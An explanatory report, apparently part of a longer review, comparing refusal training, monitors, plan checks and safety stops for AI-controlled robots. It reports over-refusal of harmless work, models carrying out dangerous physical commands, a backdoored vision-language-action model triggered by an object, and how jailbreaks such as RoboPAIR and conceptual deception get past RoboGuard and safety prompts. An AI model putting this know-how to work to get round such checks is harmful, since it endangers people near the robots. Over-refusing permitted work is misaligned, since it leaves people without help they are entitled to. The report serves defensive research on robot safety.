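Even a test of a complete production system may lead researchers to credit the wrong defence for a refusal. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) compared two monitors on harmful requests sent as images. With a monitor that could process images, the system refused all 100 requests, and the monitor blocked 99 of them. With a text-only monitor, which blocked none, the system still refused 91. The model apparently refused those 91 itself, so although the image monitor blocked 99 requests, it probably added only about nine refusals.

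Karne's study and Anthropic's also cover different subjects. The model that rewrote Karne's requests refused to rewrite 29 of them, mostly about biology, so Karne left those out. Karne's results therefore provide little evidence about biological weapons. Anthropic's study does not cover fraud and other non-violent crime, where Gemma answered 69% of the indirect requests.

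## What changes for each defence when a request controls a machine?

In the report so far, the model's output has been text. A language model can also control a robot, usually as a planner or as a vision-language-action model.

A planner works in words or code. When told to clean the kitchen, it breaks the goal into steps such as finding the sponge, picking it up and wiping the counter. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* explains that other software then turns each step into calls to movement functions, scripts or motor commands. Sensors report the result to the model, which can revise the plan if the robot has dropped the sponge. Some planners write a whole program in advance, while others receive new camera images at each turn and choose where to move the gripper next.

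A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into motion, without writing a plan first. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with a VLA called OpenVLA-OFT. It predicts eight actions at a time. Each action is a list of seven numbers, six for moving the arm and one for opening or closing the gripper.

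Robots allow two defences that chatbots lack. A plan check examines the planned actions before the robot moves. A conventional safety stop limits or halts the motors when the robot moves too fast, pushes too hard or comes too close to something.

| Defence | With a planner | With a VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model declines to write the plan or call the functions | The model has to learn a movement that serves as a refusal |
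| Input monitor | Checks the instruction before planning starts | Checks the instruction before motion starts |
| Plan check | Checks the written steps or function calls | Has only short runs of motor numbers to check |
| Safety stop | Acts on the motors, whatever the plan | Acts on the motors, whatever the model's output |

*Open questions in physical AI safety*, a forum post, predicts that plan checks will become harder. Today's checks examine a plan or a reasoning trace, but some newer systems plan entirely in internal numerical states that people can't read.

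### Hot water and a hand

In *Beyond alignment*, Robey and colleagues argue for guardrails that take context into account, since pouring hot water, for example, is harmful only if somebody's hand is in the way. In the past, a robot could simply shut down at preset limits, because engineers could anticipate most of the risks. According to GRASP Lab, the researchers propose explicit rules in the model's instructions, safety checks at several stages, and training data that covers safety. They therefore want both better models and more monitors.

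Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to pour water from the kettle into a mug. Usually the way is clear, but occasionally a child is reaching across the mug. A text-only monitor receives the same sentence both times. If it flags that sentence with probability q, its recall on the dangerous pours and its false positive rate on the safe ones are both q, so it can catch every dangerous pour only by blocking every safe one. More training would not help, because the text contains no information about whether a child is in the way.

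A text monitor has more evidence of harmful intent if the user gives a harmful reason for the request. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, added such reasons to five ordinary kitchen tasks and tested Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard. The monitors flagged 92% to 98% of the instructions that stated the harm bluntly, but at most 6% of those that implied it. People recognised the harmful intent in 82% of the implied versions. Because the monitors' thresholds came from chat, Karne and Balaji also reset them using 71 harmless robot instructions, allowing one false positive. The monitors then flagged 4% to 33% of the implied versions. The weakness Karne found in chat monitors therefore also appears with robot instructions.

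A monitor that also receives camera images could tell the two pours apart. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to judge safe and unsafe versions of the same tasks. Given only the instruction, the model wrongly flagged 25% of the safe versions and caught 91.6% of the unsafe ones. Adding an image lowered these rates to 13.8% and 83.3%. The test probably understates the value of the image, because the safe and unsafe instructions were worded differently and the text often revealed the hazard. For example, the safe version of one task named a tray as the place to put a power bank, while the unsafe version named a stove.

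The child might also reach out after the check. Chen and colleagues' judge assessed the task at the start and then about every 20 steps. Their VLA ran twice a second on a real arm, so if each run counts as a step, the checks would be about ten seconds apart, much too far apart to protect the child.

Some relevant facts are not visible. Karne and Balaji point out that the scene may not show who will suffer from an action. *Open questions in physical AI safety* gives the example of pressing on someone's chest hard enough to break ribs, which may be resuscitation or assault. Similarly, an image of a cane doesn't show whether its owner can walk without it. Lindahl (2025) reports on tests at Carnegie Mellon in which models overwhelmingly approved a command to take a wheelchair, crutch or cane from its user.

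A planner with a camera has at least as much information as a monitor that receives the same images, and it also has its own plan, but it may fail to use what it has. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Claude Fable 5.1 controlled a real robot arm and was told to combine two cleaning products that are dangerous to mix. It read both labels in 21 of 22 trials and went ahead in 18 of those 21. The tested models also rarely refused once they had started a task. Only 12 of 214 safety refusals on the real robot came partway through, and in 11 of those 12 the warning sign had been legible in the first image. A planner that has started pouring may therefore continue when a person's hand comes into view.

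A plan check could compare the next step, tilting the kettle, with the hand's current position. The check needs rules that change with the scene. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety layer that works out such rules as the robot moves, without a map or a prepared list. Its example is a hallway that calls for different movement when crowded than when empty.

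### Does refusal carry over to movement?

Planners inherit the weaknesses of the chat models inside them. In *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, Choi reported that an automated attack developed in 2024 had succeeded every time against three robot systems.

Even without a jailbreak, leading models refuse far less often when they control a robot arm than when they write text. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* tested whether this is because they fail to recognise the objects, by giving the models the same list of objects in both settings. On three tasks that would create a risk of explosion, fire or electric shock, the models refused 172 of 210 requests when they only had to describe their plan in words, but none when they controlled the simulated arm. Missing information can't explain that difference, so the learned refusal seems not to have carried over to controlling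 the arm.

A planner can also decline a command in words but still generate the code that carries it out, as *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* describes. Unlike a chatbot's refusal, which replaces the harmful answer, this refusal does not prevent the action if the robot's software runs the code.

Vision-language-action models are a harder case, because the ones Karne and Balaji tested produce only actions and so have no way to decline. One of them, π0.5, completed 97.1% of tasks when the instruction included a harmless reason and 95% to 97% when it included a harmful one, and stating the harm bluntly made no difference.

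OpenVLA-OFT completed 19 of 20 tasks when given no reason, but it could not handle the extra sentence that stated one. It completed none of the harmful requests and also failed every time the reason was harmless, a total of 560 failed runs. A tester who tried only harmful requests might have mistaken these failures for perfect refusal.

Robot training may also weaken the signals that a monitor could use. Karne and Balaji trained simple probes to separate harmful from harmless instructions, and measured how often a probe scored a random harmful instruction higher than a random harmless one. In the vision-language models behind the two VLAs, this rate was close to 100%. For implied harm, it was 20 percentage points lower in π0.5 and 27 points lower in OpenVLA-OFT. For blunt harm, it was 3 and 14 points lower, respectively.

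This contrasts with Zhao and colleagues' finding that training a chat model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its internal harmfulness signal. Learning to move a robot arm may change a model's internal representations more than learning to comply does. But the evidence is tentative. A classifier that only counted words did almost as well as the probes on the original models, so the probes may partly have picked up vocabulary. The VLAs may also still represent harm in a form that a simple probe can't detect.

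Developers can teach a VLA to refuse by defining refusal as a movement. Chen and colleagues generated examples in which the arm approaches the object in a harmful task, then returns to its resting position before the dangerous stage. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary demonstrations. On a real arm, the VLA completed 39.6% of unsafe tasks before this training and 0.4% after, while its success rate on safe tasks stayed about the same (46.0% before and 47.4% after).

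The untrained robot carried out 39.6% of the harmful tasks and probably failed most of the others through clumsiness rather than refusal, since it also failed more than half of the safe tasks. In simulation, practice on safe tasks made VLAs better at the harmful versions, although they had never trained on a harmful instruction. Training that makes a robot more capable can therefore also make it more dangerous, unless the training includes refusals.

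The trained refusals worked best when the hazard was obvious from the words or the objects. In simulation, most of the remaining failures were in tasks whose safe and unsafe versions looked almost the same. The two pours from the kettle differ only in the position of a hand, so they would be hard for this kind of training. Nobody in these tests tried to disguise a request, so the 0.4% does not measure resistance to jailbreaks.

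### Deadlines and irreversible harm

One of Luo and Han's combinations of monitors added half a second to each response. A chat user can easily wait that long, but a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about seven metres in that time.

The deadline matters less for a check made before the machine moves. A kitchen robot can wait half a second before it picks up the kettle, so an input monitor is often quick enough. Delay is harder to accommodate when new instructions or hazards arise during motion. *Open questions in physical AI safety* points out that a load keeps falling while a person reviews it. Chen and colleagues run their judge alongside the robot to avoid delaying it, but the robot then acts on an old verdict until the next one arrives. A refusal that the VLA has learned avoids both the delay and the old verdicts because it adds no separate check.

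OpenAI sometimes sends an answer while a slower monitor is still checking it. That approach does not work when a robot could cause irreversible harm, because the check has to finish while stopping the robot would still prevent the harm.

Chen and colleagues recorded when each robot came close to that point, which they call "commit". In a simulated task of pushing an object into a power socket, a VLA called NORA completed the action in 34% of runs but reached the commit stage in 62%. In many of the other runs, only a slip at the end prevented the harm. A test that counts only completed actions would score these runs as safe.

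Physical actions are not always harder to undo than text. A robot can take an object off a stove that is still cold, but nobody can recall a weapon recipe after it has spread online. Harm from one robot is also usually local, but *Open questions in physical AI safety* notes that a fleet running the same model can make the same mistake everywhere at once, so an injury in one home may mean that thousands of others face the same risk.

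### When stopping is dangerous

If a monitor blocks a chatbot's answer, the user gets nothing, which is rarely dangerous in itself, but stopping a machine in the middle of an action can be. A drone that stops flying falls. A robot that freezes while pouring from a kettle keeps pouring, so to stop safely it has to tilt the kettle back.

To test what happens when a vision-language-action (VLA) model has to abandon a task partway through, Liu and colleagues let the original model begin a forbidden task in simulation, then handed control to a version trained not to do it. Some of these versions left a stove off when they controlled the robot from the start, but turned it on every time when they took over halfway through. Liu and colleagues compare this to language models whose refusals depend on how the answer begins.

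Stopping the robot from completing forbidden tasks was not enough to make it safe. One training method cut the share of forbidden tasks it completed after a takeover from 99.7% to 11.7%, but raised the rate of physical incidents, such as dropped objects, from 12.1% to 27.5%. A test that only recorded whether the robot finished the task would have counted a dropped bottle as a success for the training method.

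Liu and colleagues then trained the VLA on a specific alternative, holding still. In demonstrations of the forbidden task, they replaced the recorded movements at every stage with a command to keep the arm still and the gripper as it was. They also trained on unchanged demonstrations of permitted tasks. The resulting model completed 1.3% of forbidden tasks after a takeover, with no recorded incidents. In two of the three groups of tasks, objects ended up an average of 3.1 centimetres from their positions at the takeover. When the training left out the permitted tasks, the model stopped completing those too, which is an extreme form of over-refusal.

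These results cover only tasks for which the researchers had already confirmed that holding still was safe. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that if an object is unstable or contact has already begun, the robot may need to make a controlled movement, such as putting the object down. The half-tilted kettle is another such case. The researchers tested only one VLA, in simulation, and trained it with one random seed.

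The same problem arises when a monitor interrupts a moving robot, because the monitor's verdict does not specify how the robot should stop. An input monitor largely avoids this by blocking the instruction before the robot starts. If the robot is already moving, its designers must have planned a safe response for each situation in which the monitor might intervene.

### Instructions from cameras and microphones

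A robot may respond to what its camera and microphone pick up as well as to a typed request. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) warn in *Embodied AI* that an attacker could arrange a scene that leads a vision-language-action (VLA) model to act dangerously, and that defences designed only for images or only for language might not account for this.

Liu and colleagues tested a related threat, in which an attacker has tampered with a VLA's training so that a particular object triggers harmful behaviour. The instruction can be the same with and without the object, so a text monitor has nothing to detect. The compromised model achieved the attacker's goal in 87.5% of runs after a takeover. Training it to hold still reduced this to zero, but the researchers had the attacker's own training examples, which a developer who doesn't know about the tampering would lack.

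Speech is easier to monitor because software can transcribe it. But a transcript alone doesn't show whether the words came from the owner, a visitor or the television, and the robot may need to treat these sources differently.

Chatbots also accept images and sound, so they share this problem. But a chat user usually chooses which image to send, while a robot's camera records whatever is in front of it, including anything an attacker has left there.

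### What is easier with a robot

Unlike a chatbot, which can write anything, a planner can only use the functions its developer provides, so no prompt can make it open the knife drawer if none of those functions does. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* notes that jailbreaks designed for chatbots often fail on robots because the resulting plans contain logical errors or call functions that don't exist. The 2024 result shows that an attacker can adapt to this. Restricting the functions also makes the robot less useful, and it does little to limit a VLA, which can move the arm in almost any way the hardware allows.

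Engineers can also limit the motion itself. Perlo and colleagues list several established tools for this, including control barrier functions. Let h be the robot's distance from the nearest person, minus a safety margin. The controller allows only movements for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a constant that the engineer chooses. If α is 1 per second, the arm can approach at up to 1 metre a second when it is 1 metre outside the margin, but at only 10 centimetres a second when it is 10 centimetres outside. It has to slow down as it gets closer, whatever the language model tells it to do. A jailbreak can't change the rule unless it can also change the controller.

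This rule prevents collisions but doesn't account for hot water, so an arm can keep its distance from a child and still pour the water onto the child's hand. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, a position paper from 2026, classes collisions as a problem of action safety, which concerns physical limits, and the spill as a problem of decision safety, which concerns whether an action is appropriate in context. Its third category is human-centred safety, meaning that the robot acts in line with people's intentions and expectations. *Open questions in physical AI safety* claims that existing methods handle action safety well and that almost nothing protects decision safety. This fairly describes conventional controls, but the scene-based checks and trained refusals described above are early attempts at decision safety.

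Fazl Barez, who worked on *Beyond alignment*, wants protections that work even when the AI is wrong. Writing for the Oxford Martin School, he calls for zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, and for a physical emergency brake. Both would work regardless of how an attacker worded a request. But the zones depend on sensors that detect people reliably, and a zone wide enough to keep boiling water away from a hand would also stop the robot from handing someone a cup.

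An emergency brake needs someone or something to trigger it in time. In Chen and colleagues' trials on a real arm, an operator supervised every run with an emergency stop within reach, which few households could arrange. The brake also has to leave the robot in a safe state. Cutting the power works well when an arm is wiping a table but poorly when it is holding a full kettle.

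## How well have defences worked in tests on robots?

The first researchers to test jailbreaks on robots each used their own small set of instructions and often counted only the attacks that a defence blocked. *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test that also counts how many harmless instructions the model still accepts.

The test covers 18 categories of harm, which the researchers drew from industrial safety standards, accident reports and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Some involve physical injury, such as collisions and crushing, and others involve secret recording, theft or trespassing. Each of the 590 scenes is a still image with one harmful and one harmless instruction. In one scene, the harmful instruction is to smash a water bottle against the counter and the harmless one is to put it in a drawer. Five of the six datasets each use 100 images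 from existing collections, including one from self-driving cars. The sixth has 90 generated images, five for each category.

### Harmful instructions without a jailbreak

With no jailbreak and no added defence, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google model built for robots, rejected 88% of the harmful instructions. Four general-purpose models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic rejected 94% to 98%. All five accepted about 95% or more of the harmless instructions. Most of Gemini Robotics-ER's failures came from two datasets, on which it rejected 65% and 75% of the harmful instructions. It rejected at least 96% on each of the others.

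These instructions were easy to recognise as harmful. Yeke and colleagues had another model write most of them and told it to leave no doubt that they were malicious. Instructions that only implied harm, which Karne and Balaji's monitors mostly missed, would be a harder test. The task was also simple, because the prompt told each model to answer "deny" to malicious requests and "okay" to harmless ones, not to plan a movement.

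Many models did much worse when they had to write the robot's commands. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* put each of its 72 models in charge of a robot in a simulated patient room. The 270 harmful requests included instructions to ignore an emergency alarm and to give a patient somebody else's medication. On average, the models' responses broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles 54.4% of the time, with rates ranging from 6.3% for the best model to 98.1% for the worst.

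Part of the gap between the two tests comes from the choice of models. The medical study included many small or old open-weight models, and the median violation rate was 72.8% for open-weight models and 23.7% for proprietary ones. Anthropic's Claude models averaged 13.5%. The study also suggests that requiring models to write commands in a fixed format makes them less likely to refuse. This would fit the results of *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, but the medical study did not test the same instructions with and without the fixed format.

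The models were more likely to obey harmful instructions that resembled ordinary clinical work, such as changing the settings on a device, than instructions to steal supplies or destroy equipment. Among open-weight models, larger and newer ones were safer. Extra training on medicine did not reliably improve safety, since only 7 of 14 medical models were safer than the general models they came from. This is a problem for hospitals, because privacy rules may require them to run an open-weight model on their own computers.

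On average, the models refused 11.9% of harmless instructions. Across all 72 models, this over-refusal rate had no clear relationship with the violation rate. Within the Claude and Gemini families, however, models with fewer violations tended to over-refuse more. Claude Opus 4.6 refused about a third of the harmless instructions.

*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, a 2024 paper by Azeem, Hundt and colleagues at King's College London, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Birmingham, applied a stricter standard, under which a robot system is unsafe if even one instruction makes it fail dangerously. Every model tested failed to meet it. According to Lindahl, several models approved the removal of mobility aids and rated it acceptable or feasible for a robot to threaten office workers with a kitchen knife or photograph someone in a shower. A model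 that calls a crime feasible would not necessarily help to commit it, so some of these ratings are weaker evidence of danger than a plan would be.

Azeem and colleagues also found harm that neither refusals nor input monitors would address, because the user had not asked for anything harmful. They asked two older models to choose a robot's facial expression for different people, and one of them, Mistral 7B, chose disgust for Christians, Muslims and Jews.

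### How RoboGuard checks a plan

Yeke and colleagues then tested two added defences against jailbreaks. One was a safety prompt, which they credit to Google researchers. It reminds the model that the scene is real and that its answers have real consequences. The prompt contains no rules about what to refuse, so it relies on the model's judgement.

The other was RoboGuard, a plan check introduced by Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*. Its operator first gives it some general rules, such as "do not physically harm anyone", and a list of the functions the robot can call. While the robot works, RoboGuard receives a map of the objects and places around it. A language model works out what each rule means for that map and writes the result in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time. If the map contains a person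 and a doorway, the constraints might be

G ¬goto(person)

G (goto(doorway) → F ¬goto(doorway))

where G means "always", F means "eventually" and ¬ means "not". The first constraint forbids the robot to drive to the person. The second requires it to leave the doorway again if it goes there, so that it doesn't block the exit.

RoboGuard combines the constraints into a single condition,

φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

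where ∧ means "and". It then translates the robot's proposed plan into the same language and checks it step by step. If the plan satisfies every constraint, the robot can carry it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard substitutes a plan that does.

The model that writes the constraints works from the rules and the map, separately from the user's request, so a jailbreak can't easily influence it. The logical check guarantees that the final plan satisfies the constraints, but the constraints may be wrong. In the paper's doorway example, the model's reasoning called for the robot to leave immediately, but its formula only requires the robot to leave eventually.

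The map can also be incomplete. In one demonstration, a user told a robot to find a person and collide with them. The map showed nobody at first, so RoboGuard had no constraint to apply and let the robot explore. It blocked the collision once the robot had detected a person and added them to the map. If the robot's sensors had missed the person, RoboGuard would have had no basis for blocking the collision.

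Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on a planner built on GPT-4o, using seven kinds of harmful behaviour in ten wordings and three simulated environments. The planner refused nearly all the plain requests. RoboPAIR, the automated attack behind the 2024 results that Choi reported, succeeded 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. When the attacker could adapt to RoboGuard and see its map and constraints, the success rate rose to 5.2%. With RoboGuard, the robot still completed all the safe tasks.

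They then repeated the test on a real wheeled robot. RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful prompts when the robot had no added defence and with none when it had RoboGuard. Even if the prompts had been independent, zero successes in 35 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%.

### A near tie under attack

Yeke and colleagues got much weaker results for RoboGuard. They used RoboPAIR and three attacks from an earlier project, BadRobot, all against Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6. The table shows the share of harmful instructions rejected, averaged over the four attacks. The bottom row is a simple average of the six datasets.

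| Dataset | No added defence | Safety prompt | RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROID (robot arms) | 83.0% | 89.8% | 84.3% |
| RoboVQA (long tasks) | 42.0% | 48.0% | 48.8% |
| RH20T (tasks with physical contact) | 39.8% | 51.5% | 45.8% |
| Robo2VLM (robot arms) | 81.0% | 95.0% | 83.5% |
| PhysicalAI AV (driving) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 63.5% |
| RJB-Instructions (all 18 categories) | 52.5% | 56.7% | 65.0% |
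| Average | 59.3% | 65.9% | 65.1% |

The safety prompt did better on three datasets and RoboGuard did better on the other three, though its lead on one of them was less than a percentage point. On the driving scenes, the model rejected slightly fewer harmful instructions with the safety prompt than without it, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Yeke and colleagues conclude that neither defence is consistently better.

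The attacks differed far more than the defences did. The next table gives attack success rates, again as simple averages of the six datasets.

| Attack | No added defence | Safety prompt | RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual deception | 76% | 72% | 76% |
| RoboPAIR | 57% | 54% | 36% |
| Contextual jailbreak | 22% | 9% | 19% |
| Safety misalignment | 9% | 2% | 9% |

The safety prompt helped mainly against the two weaker attacks. RoboGuard helped mainly against RoboPAIR, the attack its developers had focused on. It stopped none of the 444 harmful instructions that got past the model through conceptual deception. An attacker who used only conceptual deception would therefore succeed on about three-quarters of the goals with either defence. The averages over four attacks thus overstate how well both defences would work against someone who could choose the attack.

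RoboGuard stopped 135 (14%) of the 958 harmful instructions that got past the model across all four attacks. It stopped 36% of the RoboPAIR attacks that got past the model, compared with about 97% in its developers' simulations.

Some of that difference probably comes from how RoboGuard translates requests into plans. Yeke and colleagues found that the translation sometimes left out words such as "boiling" or "violently", so a plan to pick up a pan and put it down looked the same whether or not the pan was boiling. RoboGuard's developers had tested it mostly on where a robot should go and what it should inspect, whereas many of the new tasks involved handling objects. The maps were also less reliable, because a model produced each one from a single image. RoboGuard might have done better with rules written for each setting and better maps.

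The scoring also affects the comparison. An attack on RoboGuard counted as a success only if the model without RoboGuard had also accepted the instruction. This makes sense for a robot that uses both layers, but it meant RoboGuard could never score worse than no defence. The safety prompt had no such limit, and it scored worse than no defence on the driving scenes.

RoboGuard's perfect score on harmless instructions is also doubtful. It accepted all of them in every dataset, but the model alone accepted only 89% in two datasets. A robot that needed approval from both would not carry out the instructions the model rejected, so the 100% apparently leaves out the model's own refusals.

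### What the benchmark cannot rank

The two added defences are a safety prompt, which doesn't change the model's weights, and RoboGuard, which checks a plan against a map of the scene. Neither is refusal training or a text-only input monitor, so Yeke and colleagues do not show whether refusal training or an input monitor would better protect a robot. The RoboGuard and medical-robot studies do not compare the two either.

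The benchmark comes closest to measuring refusal training when it tests models without an added defence. In those tests, Gemini Robotics-ER's rejection rate fell from 88% on plain instructions to an average of 59% under attack. Yeke and colleagues did not attack the other four models, which may resist jailbreaks better, since they all did better on plain instructions.

No robot moved in any of these tests. Gemini gave a single verdict on a still image, so the tests did not cover an attacker who changes the scene or adds a new instruction partway through a task.

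### When a safety prompt gets in the way

Safety prompts need no retraining, but they cannot give a model judgement it lacks. In the medical-robot study, 17 models had violated ethical principles more than 80% of the time. Adding an instruction to be responsible and avoid harmful content lowered their average violation rate only from 90.1% to 84.6%. One small medical model, MedGemma 4B, began to refuse almost everything, and its over-refusal rate rose from 7% to 96.3%.

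More detailed instructions may help. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had models write rules for robots based on images and hospital injury reports. With the best generated rules in its prompt, a model's judgements about which actions were undesirable matched people's 84.3% of the time, more often than with rules written by people or with no rules. Automatic revision raised agreement for one set of rules from 68.7% to 80.6%. These scores do not show how well the rules withstand jailbreaks.

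A prompt that makes a robot more cautious can also stop it from giving useful care. Xie, Rice and Correll (2025), in *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, asked three models to choose the forces a robot should apply to a person in a picture. Some tasks were harmful, such as breaking a wrist, and others were helpful, such as setting a dislocated one. The safety prompt quoted Asimov's rule against injuring people and told the model to stop if it might break that rule. In a second test, the models only had to choose how firmly the robot should grip.

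| Test | Safety prompt | Harmful tasks attempted | Helpful tasks attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a force | No | 53% | 50% |
| Planning a force | Yes | 19% | 38% |
| Choosing a grip | No | 67% | 91% |
| Choosing a grip | Yes | 1.7% | 45% |

The safety prompt stopped more harmful contact than helpful contact, but the loss of helpful contact varied greatly between models. When GPT-4.1 Mini planned a force, the prompt cut the share of harmful tasks it attempted from 84% to 27%, and the share of helpful tasks only from 75% to 72%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused every harmful grip even without the prompt, so adding it brought no benefit in that test, and the share of helpful grips the model attempted fell from 73% to zero.

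Xie and colleagues counted the model as attempting a task whenever it proposed enough force, whether or not the action would have worked. A "helpful" answer could therefore have injured the patient, and some refusals may have been wise. One of the helpful tasks was making a surgical incision, which few people would want a 2025 chatbot to do. The result matters more for everyday care, such as massage or moving an elderly person's arm.

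RoboJailBench would probably miss this kind of over-refusal. Most of its sample harmless instructions involving people are for the robot to stop, slow down or use a gentle grip. A model could accept all of these and still refuse to help someone who needs firm physical contact.

### Recognising danger before trying to stop it

A robot can also do harm when nobody has asked it to, because its model fails to recognise a danger. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested how well models recognise danger, using scenarios based on hospital injury reports. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic identified the most likely injury in more than 90% of the written scenarios. They were worse at predicting how a proposed action would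 change the risk, which is just as important when a model is used to check a robot's plans. The top score on that task was 74%.

The models did worse on video than on text, especially GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. They also had to identify the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were within half a second of the human judgement in 56% of the videos. A robot that relied on it could often intervene too late, even without counting the model's response time.

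Models had particular trouble applying a robot's physical limits to what they saw. For example, the instructions might say that a robot cannot lift more than 20 kilograms, and the user would then ask the model to point to objects the robot could lift. Models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of these tests. Longer reasoning generally helped, but no model's rate fell below 30%. In RoboJailBench, the Gemini models ran with extended reasoning turned off, so they might have done better with it on. A moving robot may not have time for longer reasoning, and the smaller, faster models that could run on board generally did worse.

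Training reduced these errors. Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini robotics model on 200 images paired with limits. The examples taught it to list the objects, check each one against the limit and point only to those that passed. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to penalise it for pointing to a forbidden object. The trained model broke the limits less often than all the other models, even when they used extended reasoning, and its reasoning became about half as long. It remained about as accurate at pointing to objects in general. But the researchers generated the training and test images by the same method, so the improvement may be smaller in a real kitchen or hospital.

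## Why might the ranking differ between physical threats and text misuse?

None of these robot tests compared refusal training with an input monitor, so any ranking for physical threats rests partly on argument. The arguments are easier to compare with a formula for expected loss, the average harm per request:

loss = h·q·S + (1 − h)·f·C

Here h is the share of requests that are harmful, q is the share of harmful requests that the system carries out, and S is the harm done by each one it carries out. The defence blocks a share f of harmless requests, and each blocked request causes a loss of C. The first term is the harm from missed requests, and the second is the loss from false alarms.

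### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that one in 1,000 requests to a chatbot is harmful (h = 0.001), a harmful answer does 1,000 units of harm, and wrongly blocking a harmless request does 1 unit. Refusal training lets through 10% of harmful requests and blocks 0.5% of harmless ones, so its average loss is 0.105 units per request. An input monitor in front of a model that answers everything lets through 5% of harmful requests and blocks 0.2% of harmless ones, so its average loss is 0.052 units per request, about half as much.

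Now suppose the same defences protect a robot, and 60% of harmful commands look harmless as text, like an order to pour hot water when somebody's hand is in the way. A text-only monitor misses all of these. The refusal-trained model also receives camera images, so it misses only half. Of the remaining harmful commands, the model misses 10% and the monitor misses 5%, as before. With refusal training, the robot carries out 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 34% of harmful commands. With the monitor, it carries out 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 62%, so refusal training is now the better defence.

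If the monitor also receives the images and misses only 30% of the commands that look harmless as text, its q falls to 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 20%, and it ranks first again.

| Defence on the robot | Harmful commands carried out | Loss if C = 1 | Loss if C = 100 | Loss if C = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Refusal training | 34% | 0.34 | 0.84 | 2.84 |
| Text-only monitor | 62% | 0.62 | 0.82 | 1.62 |
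| Monitor with camera images | 20% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

C is higher in the last two columns because stopping a machine partway through a task can be dangerous. At C = 100, the text-only monitor does slightly better than refusal training because it blocks fewer harmless commands, although it misses far more harmful ones. At C = 500, a wrongful stop does half as much damage as a harmful action, and all three defences are worse than having no defence.

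C can also differ between defences. An input monitor that blocks a command before the robot moves usually does little damage. A monitor that keeps checking camera images during the movement may raise a false alarm and stop the robot while it is holding a kettle. If each wrongful stop adds a loss of 100, and each wrongful refusal by the model, which refuses only before the robot starts, adds a loss of 1, refusal training now has the lower loss, at 0.34 compared with 0.40 for the monitor, although the monitor still misses fewer harmful commands.

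### Does greater harm change the order?

Writing R for refusal training and M for the monitor, and assuming the same C for both, refusal training has the lower loss when

h·S·(q_M − q_R) > (1 − h)·C·(f_R − f_M)

In the chatbot example, the monitor lets through fewer harmful requests and blocks fewer harmless ones, so no value of S can rank refusal training higher. Greater harm makes each missed request worse, but it can reverse the ranking only if one defence misses fewer harmful requests and the other blocks fewer harmless ones.

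Much of the concern about robots is about S. The Physical AI Safety Institute argues in *The Case for Physical AI Safety* that an AI system which can only write has to get a person to act, and that a robot removes this need. It cites a pending lawsuit in which Google's Gemini allegedly told a man to stage a "catastrophic accident" at a storage unit at Miami's airport. The man gave up waiting for the truck he was meant to destroy and went home, which a capable robot might not have done.

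This is a good reason to spend more on both defences, but it doesn't show which is better. It also applies mostly to future robots. The institute itself thinks that current AI systems could more easily get people to act than control a robot well enough.

### The case for a changed ranking

The best reason to expect a different ranking is that a command's danger can depend on facts that are not in the text. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* gives the example of "move forward", which is safe in open space and catastrophic near a cliff. A text-only monitor can't tell these situations apart, but the model controlling the robot often already has camera images. The invented example assumes that 60% of harmful commands look harmless as text, and refusal training ranks above input monitoring once that share reaches about 10%.

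The true share of harmful instructions that are recognisable from their text alone is unknown, because researchers choose the mix of instructions in their tests. Yeke and colleagues had most of their harmful instructions written to be unambiguous, which would favour a text-only monitor. A test made up entirely of commands like "move forward" would favour the model.

A text-only monitor would also add less to refusal training on the robot than on the chatbot. If the two defences in the example failed independently, adding the monitor would cut the share of harmful requests carried out from 10% to 0.5% on the chatbot, but only from 34% to about 30% on the robot. The defences tend to fail on the same requests, so the real improvement would probably be smaller in both cases.

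This argument is weak because it assumes that the model acts on what its camera shows. Leading models refused only 18% to 25% of harmful instructions when they controlled a simulated robot arm. If the model in the example refused 25% of harmful commands, the robot would carry out the other 75%, and even the text-only monitor would do better. The Physical AI Safety Institute describes another case, in which Claude photographed confidential material for a user while steering a robot, although the same model refuses to reveal a user's secrets in text.

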